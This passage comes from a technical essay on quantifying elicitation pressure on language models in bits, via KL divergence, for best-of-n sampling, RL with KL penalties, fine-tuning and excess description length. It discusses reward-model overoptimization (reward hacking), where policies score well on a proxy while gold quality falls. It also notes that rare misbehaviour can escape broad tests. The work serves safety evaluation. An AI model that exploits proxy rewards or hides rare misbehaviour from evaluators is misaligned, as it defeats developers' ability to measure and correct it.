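| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 21.8 | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 100% | 28.5 | 19.9 |

With a thousand samples, the policy has hardly changed. Going from ten million samples to a billion also hardly changes it, because the behaviour is already practically certain, but the formula adds almost 7 bits.

An upper bound on the KL is the cautious choice only for some purposes. Beirami and colleagues wanted to guarantee that selection leaves a model's other abilities largely intact, so overstating the KL is safe for them. But when a developer argues that a dangerous behaviour appears only under great elicitation pressure, an overstated KL makes the model look more robust than it is.

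The estimator of Beirami and colleagues needs care here too, because it assumes that no two responses have the same score. If we plug in the probabilities of individual long responses, which are tiny, it returns 18.0 bits. If we treat the grader's verdict as the output, it returns 17.9 bits when the behaviour appears and almost zero otherwise. The average is 8.97 bits, which matches the true value to two decimal places, but calculating it this way requires already knowing the baseline rate.

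An evaluator who doesn't know the baseline rate can keep sampling until the behaviour appears. Beirami and colleagues call this rewind-and-repeat, and its KL is the full surprisal of 19.9 bits. They found a simple way to estimate the surprisal from the number of draws. If the first success comes on draw M, then

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M−1)

is an unbiased estimate of the surprisal in nats. A first success on the thousandth draw gives 7.5 nats, or 10.8 bits. For rare behaviours, a single estimate of this kind has a standard deviation of about 1.9 bits, so it is worth repeating the search several times and averaging.

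### How efficiently best-of-n uses its KL

For scorers that rank responses finely, the standard formula has a different use. Gui and colleagues asked how often a policy's response beats one from the reference policy, as judged by the scorer, and what the highest possible win rate is at a given KL. Best-of-n wins n/(n+1) of the time, because the comparison involves n+1 equally good draws and the reference policy has only one of them. (Ties can only lower this figure.)

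The optimal policy multiplies the probability of a response with rank u by a factor proportional to e^(cu), where the constant c sets how strongly the policy favors high-ranked responses. Best-of-n wins almost as often as the optimal policy with the same KL. The gap is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the optimal policy wins about 67.6%. A variant called Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of samples, comes even closer. Its KL is within 0.007 nats of the optimal policy's, according to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025).

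Some ways of filtering samples use KL less efficiently than best-of-n. At 0.64 nats, rewind-and-repeat with a threshold on the score wins 74% of the time, while best-of-4 wins 80%. Beirami and colleagues still consider rewind-and-repeat better for raising the score on a fixed computing budget, so which method is better depends on whether KL or computation is the constraint.

Since best-of-n is close to optimal, log n − (n−1)/n is nearly the smallest KL that can produce a win rate of n/(n+1). It can therefore serve as a baseline for graded quality, as the two-outcome minimum does for a behaviour that is either present or absent. If a fine-tuned model wins 80% of the time at a KL of 5 nats, more than 4 of those nats come from changes that the win rate didn't require.

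Gui and colleagues saw such side effects when they fine-tuned a small model, Pythia-2.8B, to imitate best-of-8. Models that reached comparable win rates through standard preference training gave responses nearly twice as long on average. The estimated KL reflected these changes in length poorly, and they note that estimating KL from a limited sample of responses is very difficult. Calculating the KL of best-of-n from n and the pattern of ties avoids this problem.

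### A smoothed version

Soft best-of-n draws N responses as before, but picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(β × score). With β = 0, the scores have no effect and the result is the reference policy. A very large β gives ordinary best-of-n. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) studied soft best-of-n mainly as a protection against unreliable scorers, and found that it reduced the damage from a weak reward model at large N.

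They also proved a bound on its KL. For scores between 0 and 1,

KL ≤ log [ N / (1 + (N−1) e^(−β)) ]

With N = 64 and β = 2, this bound is 1.9 nats, and it never exceeds β, however large N is. A smoothed search is therefore controlled by both N and β, and N alone is a poor measure of how far the policy moved. For very large β the bound becomes log N, which is up to one nat looser than the standard formula.

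This bound has a serious weakness as a measure of elicitation pressure, because it does not depend on how rare the high-scoring responses are. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, demonstrated this with a model that had only eight possible outputs, so they could compute every KL exactly. They kept the range of scores fixed and moved the high scores from common outputs to rare ones. The true KL rose substantially, but the bound stayed the same.

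Their alternative computes log N minus the entropy of the N candidates' selection probabilities for each batch, then averages over many batches. The result is never below the true KL, and it exceeds the KL the policy would reach with unlimited samples by less than 1 bit. In the eight-output experiment, it stayed close to the exact values.

The same calculation works for ordinary best-of-n with ties if we average log(n/k), where k is the number of candidates that share the top score. In the one-in-a-million example, log(n/k) is zero when no response shows the behaviour and 19.4 bits when exactly one does, and its average is 9.5 bits. The true KL is 9.0 bits, while the standard formula gives 18.0. Unlike the estimator of Beirami and colleagues, this method needs only the scores, so an evaluator could use it on a model that doesn't reveal its probabilities.

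### Other divergences, and a limit on every output

*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the upper bound on KL to several other divergences, and to tied scores and infinite sets of responses. The proof first treats the scores as continuous, which makes each divergence easy to calculate, and then applies the data-processing inequality.

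For best-of-64, the total variation distance from the reference policy, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of responses, is at most 0.92. KL(reference || best-of-64) is at most 58.8 nats, compared with 3.2 nats in the usual direction. The reverse KL is so large because half of the reference policy's responses are in the bottom half of the ranking, and best-of-64 almost never returns a response from there.

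Mroueh's bounds also cover the Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL and gives more weight to the largest probability ratios as a parameter called the order increases. At infinite order, the divergence depends only on the largest ratio and is called the max-divergence. For best-of-n it is at most log n, so best-of-n never multiplies the probability of any output by more than n.

This is because best-of-n can return a response only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times the response's baseline probability. This bound holds regardless of how the scorer works or how often scores tie. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) confirms this with an exact expression for the ratio.

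The limit also holds for a whole behaviour, since one of the n draws has to show it. If half of a model's best-of-64 responses show some behaviour, its baseline rate must be at least 1 in 128. Without this limit, a KL of 4.58 bits would allow a baseline as low as about 1 in 2,300. A fine-tuned or steered model with the same KL has no limit on how much more likely a single output can become, which matters most when the output is rare and very harmful.

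## Reinforcement learning and reward overoptimization

In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, a scorer rates them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated responses more likely. Many rounds of this can produce a much larger KL divergence from the original model than best-of-n sampling, whose KL grows only with the logarithm of n. Developers have to measure the KL from reinforcement learning because it depends on how training proceeds, and no formula converts training steps into nats.

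### The optimum under a KL penalty

A developer who wants to keep the model near the reference policy can subtract a penalty from the reward. Training then tries to maximize

J(π) = average reward − β · KL(π || reference)

where π is the policy in training and β is the price of one nat in units of reward. To find the best possible policy, write r(y) for the reward of response y and define

π*(y) = reference(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

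where the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into J gives

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π || π*)

The first term is the same for every policy, and KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest exactly when π equals π*. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert calls π* the reward-tilted reference. A large β keeps π* close to the reference, while a small β concentrates π* on the responses with the highest reward.

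For elicitation, let the reward be 1 if a response shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The ideal policy then multiplies the odds of the behaviour by exp(1/β) and preserves the relative probabilities of responses with the same reward, so its KL is exactly the two-outcome minimum. With β = 0.1, a one-in-a-million behaviour appears in 2.2% of responses, at a KL of 0.28 bits. With β = 0.05, it appears in 99.8%, at 19.9 bits. The penalty coefficient is therefore a poor measure of pressure, even though papers report it more often than the resulting KL.

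Graded rewards give a different formula. Suppose the reference policy's rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Reweighting by exp(r/β) shifts the whole curve up by σ²/β and costs σ²/(2β²) nats, so

gain in average reward = σ · √(2 · KL)

A reward gain of one standard deviation requires a KL of at least half a nat, and a gain of four requires at least 8 nats. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the same bound in a simplified model of training with normally distributed rewards, where no policy can gain more from a given KL. Best-of-n comes close to this bound. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, at a KL of 5.9 nats, while the ideal policy would gain 3.44 for the same KL.

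### Measuring overoptimization with a stand-in for human raters

The reward usually comes from a model of human preferences, and a policy can learn to score higher on that model while its answers get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this happens as KL grows. The practice of plotting performance against KL as an amount of optimization comes mainly from this paper.

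"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard because collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive. The gold model picked the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. The study set aside 10% of these pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. It then optimized a language model against each proxy, using both best-of-n and PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm), and tracked the gold score. All but one set of the PPO experiments had no KL penalty.

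The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. One question in their tests was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 samples was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. (Single questions are noisy. By 30,000 samples the winner was a pothole, which the gold model liked better than the sponge.)

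Averaged over many questions, the results followed simple curves. With d for the square root of the KL in nats, and zero for the average gold score of the initial policy, they are

best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, a describes how fast the gold score rises at first and b how strongly overoptimization pulls it down.

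Setting the slope of the best-of-n curve to zero gives a − 2bd = 0, so it peaks at d = a/2b. For reinforcement learning the condition is a − b log d − b = 0, which gives log d = a/b − 1. Squaring d turns both into a KL:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL at the peak | a²/4b² | e^(2a/b − 2) |
| Gold score at the peak | a²/4b | b · e^(a/b − 1) |
| KL at which the gain is gone | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

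The caption to the paper's plot of peak scores gives a/2b as the peak score, but a/2b is the value of d where the peak occurs. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues think it probably fails for very small KLs. They tried alternatives with a finite slope there, but these either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" bases its best-of-n formula on data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats of KL divergence. The formula then accurately predicted the results of a later experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. This was an advance prediction, whereas the form of the reinforcement learning fit was chosen after seeing the data.

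The constants also changed smoothly with proxy size, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak gold score for other proxy sizes. Policy size mattered less than they expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. A proxy might learn to reward longer answers, for example, and keep doing so far beyond the point where length helps. If the proxy were just the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for noise, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. Overoptimization can also mislead an evaluator who elicits a behaviour with an imperfect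 grader. At high KL, training may produce responses that score well without showing the behaviour, and the evaluator has to check for this before concluding that the behaviour appeared.

### More KL for the same gain

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score or the same degree of overoptimization. They think this is because best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, whereas each reinforcement learning step starts from where the last one ended. Without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

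They used the standard formula for the KL of best-of-n, which is an upper bound, so correcting it could only widen the gap.

They concluded from this that KL "should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between different optimization algorithms". KL worked well within one method, with clean curves and consistent peaks. They gave two reasons why it fails across methods. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL without raising either score. A very small but well-aimed change can also alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

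This is the most serious objection to a common unit, but it applies much more to the total KL than to the minimum KL needed for a given change in behaviour. Movement unrelated to the reward doesn't raise that minimum, and even a well-targeted change requires at least that much KL. An evaluator can therefore still use the minimum to compare a trained model with best-of-n, and report the remaining KL separately.

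The extra KL makes reinforcement learning a poor tool for inferring baseline rates. If training makes a behaviour certain at a KL of 60 nats, the baseline rate is only guaranteed to be at least about one in 10²⁶, a bound too low to be useful to an evaluator.

Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao made the same point in OpenAI's post on Goodhart's law, where they wrote that "not all nats are equal." They found that best-of-n improves the objectives more per nat than reinforcement learning when the KL is small, but needs more computation when the KL is large. In tasks such as summarization, they could usually reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall.

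When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL, the curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike, though not identical. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger increase in proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, but it later peaked at a higher gold score.

Proxy reward can't serve as a general unit, because its scale is arbitrary and it can only compare methods that optimize the same scorer. But Yudkowsky's measure can convert a proxy score into bits, based on how often the reference policy scores at least as high. Changes to the policy that don't affect the score then add no bits. Gao and colleagues' result suggests that these bits would compare the two methods better than KL does, at least for scores common enough to estimate by sampling, though they did not test this.

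Their analysis of repeated training also suggests a way to add up pressure over several stages. To estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model k times, they assumed that the square roots of the stages' KLs add up, which implies that the gold score increases by b · d · log k. This assumption is better than adding the KLs themselves, but it isn't exact. In the earlier example of a model that goes from 1% to 10% compliance and then to 50%, adding the KLs gives 0.95 bits, and adding their square roots and squaring the sum gives 1.7 bits, while the true total is 2.33 bits.

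### Whether a KL penalty changes the comparison

One objection is that the main comparison left out the KL penalty that developers normally used at the time, and that penalizing drift from the initial model would make reinforcement learning waste less KL.

In theory, the ideal policy under a KL penalty gets the highest possible reward for its KL, so it can't be less efficient than best-of-n. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that this policy and best-of-n converge in a simplified setting where n grows exponentially with response length. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the result to text in which each token can depend on earlier ones, and measures the gap as KL per token. The inefficiency that Gao and colleagues found must therefore come from how training works in practice.

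The only direct test gives little support to the reply. Gao and colleagues trained with several penalty strengths, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL, which only widened the gap between proxy and gold. Even with a penalty, the trained policy needed clearly more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score. Lambert's textbook nevertheless says that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to the training settings, so the question is still open for other setups.

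In the comments on Buck's (2022) post about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*, Buck pointed out that training with a penalty should end at the reweighted policy π*, and saw no general reason why this would be worse than best-of-n at the same reward. Sam Marks replied with a toy model that mixes three components: one produces answers that are both true and persuasive, one produces answers that are only true, and one produces answers that are only persuasive. Picking the most persuasive outputs of the mixture also tends to pick true ones. But if the purely persuasive component is the most persuasive of the three, reinforcement learning gives it all the weight, and the answers no longer tend to be true.

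Paul Christiano replied that this toy model can't represent the distribution that filtering produces, and that under a KL penalty the mismatch can arise only from such a limit. Marks agreed that the limit mattered and was sceptical that the example explained the overoptimization seen in experiments. The example is still a useful warning for elicitation, because a real network may not be able to reach π* either. The network's KL and side effects then depend on which approximation training finds.

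### A larger repeat in 2026

Aouad and colleagues repeated the best-of-n part of the experiment with newer and larger models. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt.

They predicted that the achievable gold reward grows roughly with

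√( min{ log M, K } )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL in nats. More KL helps until K reaches about log M, and beyond that the policy risks fitting the proxy's errors. On this account, the KL that a proxy can withstand depends on how much its training data reveals about the gold reward. Multiplying the data by ten adds only about 2.3 nats.

The curve √(log M) fitted the peak gold scores well, with an R² (the share of the variation that a curve explains) of 0.99 for the smallest proxy with noiseless labels. Curves proportional to M or √M fitted much worse. For the smallest proxy, though, log M fitted almost as well as √(log M), and slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the peak grows slowly with M than that it grows exactly as √(log M).

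The same pattern held when they replaced best-of-n with exponential reweighting, the ideal form of reinforcement learning under a KL penalty. But they computed this by reweighting existing samples, without training a policy. The agreement they found between the two methods therefore doesn't conflict with the warning from Gao and colleagues, which concerns what happens during training, before a policy reaches that ideal. No one appears to have compared best-of-n with trained policies at this larger scale.

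### The KL penalty in current training

According to Lambert, the first team to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models set a target KL and used a controller that raised β when KL was above the target and lowered it when KL was below. Runs with different random seeds ended at the same KL, which made them easier to compare. Later developers mostly used a small fixed β.

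Many developers have now dropped the penalty, especially when training with verifiable rewards, where a program rather than a reward model checks the answer. Lambert considers such rewards much less prone to overoptimization. The developers of GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and the recipes for Moonshot's Kimi K2 to K3 models use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. Lambert's team tried a small penalty when training agents to work in a computer terminal. It made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team set β to zero.

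*Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model for science and mathematics problems, removed the KL penalty because its two GPUs did not have enough memory for both the policy and the reference model. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a system to help with peer review, keeps the penalty, with a coefficient of 0.1, to prevent overoptimization. Its reference policy had already been fine-tuned, so the penalty does not measure the divergence caused by that earlier training.

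Newer recipes try to limit a different kind of drift. In large training runs, the copy of the model that generates responses often lags behind the copy that learns from them, and the two may run on different software. Developers now exclude tokens on which the copies disagree too much. This keeps training stable but puts no limit on the total distance from the initial model. (Reinforcement learning may still move a model less than supervised fine-tuning does, a finding known as RL's Razor that the section on fine-tuning takes up.)

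An evaluator can't assume that a developer limited or even recorded the KL divergence from the reference policy. Measuring it afterwards requires access to the probabilities of both the trained model and the reference model.

### Large effects from a few tokens

Training with verifiable rewards can greatly improve a model while barely changing its next-token probabilities at most positions. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with versions trained by two reinforcement learning recipes, SimpleRL and DAPO. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, the trained and original models gave nearly identical probabilities at more than 98% of token positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. DAPO has no KL penalty, so the changes can be sparse without one. Supervised fine-tuning changed noticeably more positions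 in a controlled comparison.

Meng and colleagues tested whether the few changed positions mattered by letting the original model write its answers but having the SimpleRL model choose the token wherever the two disagreed strongly. Fewer than 40 such substitutions per response, under 4% of the tokens, raised accuracy on the 2024 contest from about 8% to about 25%, the trained model's level. Substituting fewer than 30 of the original model's tokens into each of the trained model's responses lowered its accuracy to about 8%. DAPO had larger gains and needed more substitutions in both directions.

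This is good evidence that well-aimed changes can have large effects, as Gao and colleagues had argued. It doesn't show how few nats such changes need, because Meng and colleagues measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence. That divergence compares each model with the average of the two, treats them symmetrically and never exceeds 1 bit at any position. It is convenient for finding changed tokens, but it obscures how improbable the new choice used to be. Making a one-in-a-hundred token certain gives a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.96 bits, and making a one-in-a-million token certain gives almost exactly 1 bit. The corresponding KLs are 6.6 and 19.9 bits.

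Most changes moved probability among tokens that were already plausible under the original model, which suggests the KL per changed token was usually modest. Divergence was highest near the start of a response, where its approach is set, and rose slightly again at the end.

### Errors in estimating KL

During training, developers estimate KL from the tokens that the policy happens to generate. Let ρ be the reference policy's probability for such a token divided by the current policy's. Two estimators are common:

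K1 = −log ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

K1 and K3 both give the correct KL when averaged over the policy's own samples. K1 is often negative for a single token, while K3 is never negative and usually varies less. K3's advantage is small when the policy has moved far from the reference model. For example, suppose a behaviour's probability rises from one in a million to one half, and each sample records only whether the behaviour occurs. The true KL is 9.0 bits, and a single-sample estimate has a standard deviation of 10.0 bits with K1 and 8.5 bits with K3.

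A correct estimate of KL can still make a bad penalty. Training follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights alters the objective most, and the gradient of an estimate need not match the gradient of the KL. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared the four ways of adding K1 or K3 either to the reward or directly to the loss that training minimizes:

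| Estimator | Added to | Gradient | Training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K1 | reward | correct | stable |
| K1 | loss | zero on average | unstable |
| K3 | reward | biased | collapsed |
| K3 | loss | biased | stable |

Models of 7 and 8 billion parameters trained on mathematics problems performed better on both mathematics and other tasks when the gradient was correct. Yet GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, popularized adding the K3 estimator of KL divergence to the loss.

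That choice matters particularly for elicitation. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) explains that the gradient of K3 in the loss follows KL(reference || pushed) instead of the intended KL(pushed || reference). This penalizes new outputs much less. Raising a one-in-a-million behaviour to a probability of one half adds only 1.0 bit of KL(reference || pushed), against 9.0 bits in the intended direction. A developer who reports training with a KL penalty may therefore have done much less to discourage rare behaviours than the report suggests. The same paper, which trains models that don't generate text strictly from left to right, also found that K1 estimates fell sharply below zero when K1 was used as the penalty. The true KL can't be negative, so K1 had also failed as a measurement.

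Rounding errors can make a computed KL wrong even when the formula is exact. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the KL functions in PyTorch, the software library most researchers use to train neural networks. When two distributions are very close, their KL is tiny, but the usual formulas compute it by adding and subtracting much larger numbers, so the rounding error can exceed the KL itself. For simple distributions with a true KL near 10⁻⁷, over 85% of the results in 32-bit arithmetic were off by at least 1%. In 16-bit arithmetic, the same happened near 10⁻³. At still smaller KLs, about 30% of the 32-bit results were negative.

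The standard advice is to replace negative KL values with zero, but this doesn't correct the errors in positive values. More precise arithmetic helps only partly. Yang and colleagues removed nearly all the errors by rewriting the formulas. In one experiment, they started with two identical models and trained one to match the other, using only the KL as the loss. With PyTorch's built-in function, rounding errors alone caused the models to disagree on up to 97% of their top predictions.

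These errors are far too small to affect a single KL of several bits. They could matter when summed over a long response if the model's predictions have barely changed at most tokens, as in the models of Meng and colleagues. An error of 0.0005 nats per token, about the size of a rounding error in 16-bit arithmetic, adds up to half a nat over 1,000 tokens if the errors all have the same sign. Evaluators can check for this by measuring the KL between the reference model and an exact copy, which should be zero.

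## Fine-tuning: distance moved and information put in

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example responses, usually written by people or another model. Each example shows a particular wording, length and layout as well as the intended behaviour, so the model learns all of these together.

Fine-tuning can be measured in bits in two ways. The KL divergence from the reference policy measures how far the model's outputs moved, and excess description length measures how much information the training data had to supply to move them. A single example may move one model further than thousands of examples move another.

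### The same skill at different distances

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on four new tasks. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and they trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. The reinforcement learning runs rewarded success and had no KL penalty. For mathematics and chemistry, the supervised runs used correct solutions written by two stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, as training examples.

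They trained dozens of models with different settings and used unrelated benchmarks to test how much each had forgotten. With reinforcement learning, the old skills stayed almost unchanged as the new one improved. With supervised fine-tuning, models reached similar levels of the new skill only by losing old ones, most sharply in mathematics. Larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off on the chemistry task.

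To find out what determined the forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a much smaller test. They trained a three-layer network on pictures of handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could label a 4 as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A simple curve based on the KL divergence, measured only on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. Changes in the network's weights or activations explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, the same kind of curve based on KL divergence explained 71%.

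The best predictor was KL(reference || tuned), which is more sensitive to lost behaviour than KL(tuned || reference), the order that suits elicitation. The latter did almost as well in the small network, at 93%.

The digit task also shows that the same accuracy can require moving the network different distances from where it started. Suppose the original network gets the parity right 90% of the time and spreads that 90% evenly over the five labels with the correct parity. Making it always right takes log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits if it still uses those five labels equally. One supervised run instead trained the network to label every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. The required label would have started with a probability of 0.18, so perfect accuracy would take log₂(1/0.18) = 2.47 bits.

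Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which training labels give perfect accuracy with the least KL. These labels follow the network's own distribution, restricted to the right answers, and supervised fine-tuning on them caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In a separate test, a model trained to imitate the outputs of a reinforcement-learned model matched that model's trade-off between accuracy and forgetting. So the final distribution seems to matter more than the training algorithm.

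The KL of one fine-tuned model therefore doesn't measure the smallest KL that would have produced the same behavior. If a developer reports that a model had to move 200 bits before it misbehaved, most of those bits may reflect the style of the training examples.

### Why training on a model's own responses keeps it closer

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on responses it has just produced and learns from its failures. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effects of these two features by comparing four training methods on the chemistry task. The two methods that trained on the model's own current responses reached the same accuracy with much less KL than the two that used fixed data. Training against wrong answers made little difference.

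They also proved that, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, an idealised form of reinforcement learning converges to the policy with the lowest KL(tuned || reference) among those that always succeed. The proof relies on conditions that neural networks don't generally meet. It also doesn't cover graded rewards, which Gao and colleagues used when they found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n. Reinforcement learning can therefore use less KL than supervised fine-tuning but still much more than best-of-n sampling.

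An evaluator who wants to keep the KL low might sample responses from the original model and fine-tune on those that show the behaviour. These responses come from the restricted policy that has the least KL. But when Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Retaining by Doing*, with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters, it caused considerably more forgetting than reinforcement learning for a similar gain. Repeated training on a fixed sample may teach a model those particular answers as well as the behaviour. Generating fresh responses at the start of each pass through the data substantially reduced the forgetting. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most of their tests.

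The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the source of the examples. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on demonstrations written by a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model. The smaller Qwen model's own outputs were presumably more like the demonstrations.

One result fits the KL account less well. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions. Their reinforcement-learned model forgot less than their supervised one, although its KL from the original was larger. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that the original model relied on for the task, against 52% for the supervised model. However, they started reinforcement learning from the supervised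 model instead of the original, and they measured KL on the old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new one. The result is a reason to doubt that KL always predicts forgetting, but it doesn't directly test the original finding.

### Counting the information that training supplies

Elizabeth Donoway, Hailey Joren, Fabien Roger and Jan Leike defined excess description length, or EDL, in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. Take a training set of n questions with their answers, called labels. Before training on the first example, record the model's surprisal at its label. Train on that example, record the surprisal at the second label, and continue through the whole set. Then subtract what the final model would pay, on average, for n new labels of the same kind:

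EDL = (sum of the recorded costs) − n · (final model's average cost on held-out examples)

The sum has a concrete meaning. Suppose Alice wants to send the labels to Bob, who already has the questions, an identical copy of the model and the same training procedure. Bob can update his copy after each label, so each one costs Alice only its surprisal under the model as it stands at that point. At the end, Bob has the same trained model without ever receiving its weights. (If training makes several passes through the data, only the first pass counts towards the sum.)

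Suppose that, as a model trains, encoding each label takes 2 bits for the first 10 examples and 0.5 bits afterwards. With 100 examples, the total is 20 + 45 = 65 bits. The final model would need 50 bits to encode 100 new labels, so it absorbed 15 bits from training. With 1,000 examples, the two figures are 515 and 500 bits. The difference is still 15 because the extra examples taught the model nothing it could use on new questions.

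EDL can also be negative. If the final model had memorized its 100 examples so thoroughly that its loss on new examples was 0.7 bits per label, EDL would be 65 − 70 = −5 bits. Donoway and colleagues proved that the expected EDL is at least zero if no training step makes the model worse on new examples on average.

If the final model has learned the true distribution of the labels, then the expected excess code length of each label is KL(final || model just before that example). For the first label, this is KL(final || reference), the distance moved. The expected EDL is therefore at least as large as the distance moved, and it grows with the number of examples the model needs to reach the final distribution.

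In the example above, the final model is 1.5 bits from the reference on each question, and it needed 10 examples to cover that distance. If one example had been enough, the EDL would have been 1.5 bits and the KL would have been the same. An evaluator who measured only the starting and final models could not tell the two cases apart.

### Telling elicitation from teaching

Donoway and colleagues want to use this difference to tell whether fine-tuning elicited an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. A model that has a hidden ability and a model that lacks it can score equally badly before training. An actor with few resources could bring out the hidden ability, while teaching a missing one requires much more information.

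They expect the EDL per example to fall steadily as the dataset grows if training elicits an ability, and to rise at first if training teaches one. In the numerical example, after a single pass through only 5 examples, the labels still take 2 bits each to encode, so the EDL is zero. It jumps to 1.5 bits per example with 10 examples and falls to 0.15 with 100, which is the pattern they expect from teaching. If a single example is enough, the EDL per example falls from the start, from 1.5 bits with one example to 0.15 with ten.

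A series of toy models illustrates what the measure does and doesn't capture:

- **Random labels.** If labels are random, nothing about them carries over to new questions, so the expected EDL is zero however long training lasts. The KL can still be large, since a model that memorizes a random choice among four options moves 2 bits on each training question.
- **One decisive example.** Suppose 1,024 rules are equally plausible and only one of them predicts the label that appears. That label had a probability of 1 in 1,024, so it costs 10 bits, and it identifies the right rule. This is how one example can be enough to elicit an ability.
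- **Rare cases.** A rule that saves 5 bits per label but applies to one question in 10,000 improves the average by only 0.0005 bits.
- **Many parts.** If a skill has 100 separate parts and each example shows one at random, a model needs about 519 examples on average to see them all. The EDL per example can rise as the model approaches full coverage and fall afterwards.
- **Format.** A model quickly learns how to lay out its answers, which produces an early burst of EDL that has nothing to do with ability. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer.

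Averaged over the possible labels, a label cannot carry more information about the right rule than the label's own entropy. They overstate the point about decisive examples when they write that it can. A yes-or-no label can supply 10 bits when the model was almost sure of the other answer, but on average it supplies at most 1.

The toy model of rare cases matters most for safety. If a model learns to misbehave only in rare situations, EDL will be almost zero on a broad test set, so an evaluator has to measure EDL on questions where the misbehaviour could appear.

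The experiments so far support the distinction between elicitation and teaching. *Bits That Count* (2026) applied EDL to several model families on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance. Teaching a comparable skill took orders of magnitude more information. Donoway and colleagues describe an intervention in which first teaching a model multiplication turned a later task from teaching into elicitation and cut the information needed for that task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

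Whether a small dataset is enough can also depend on model size. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1 recovered substantial reasoning performance in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improved little or got worse.

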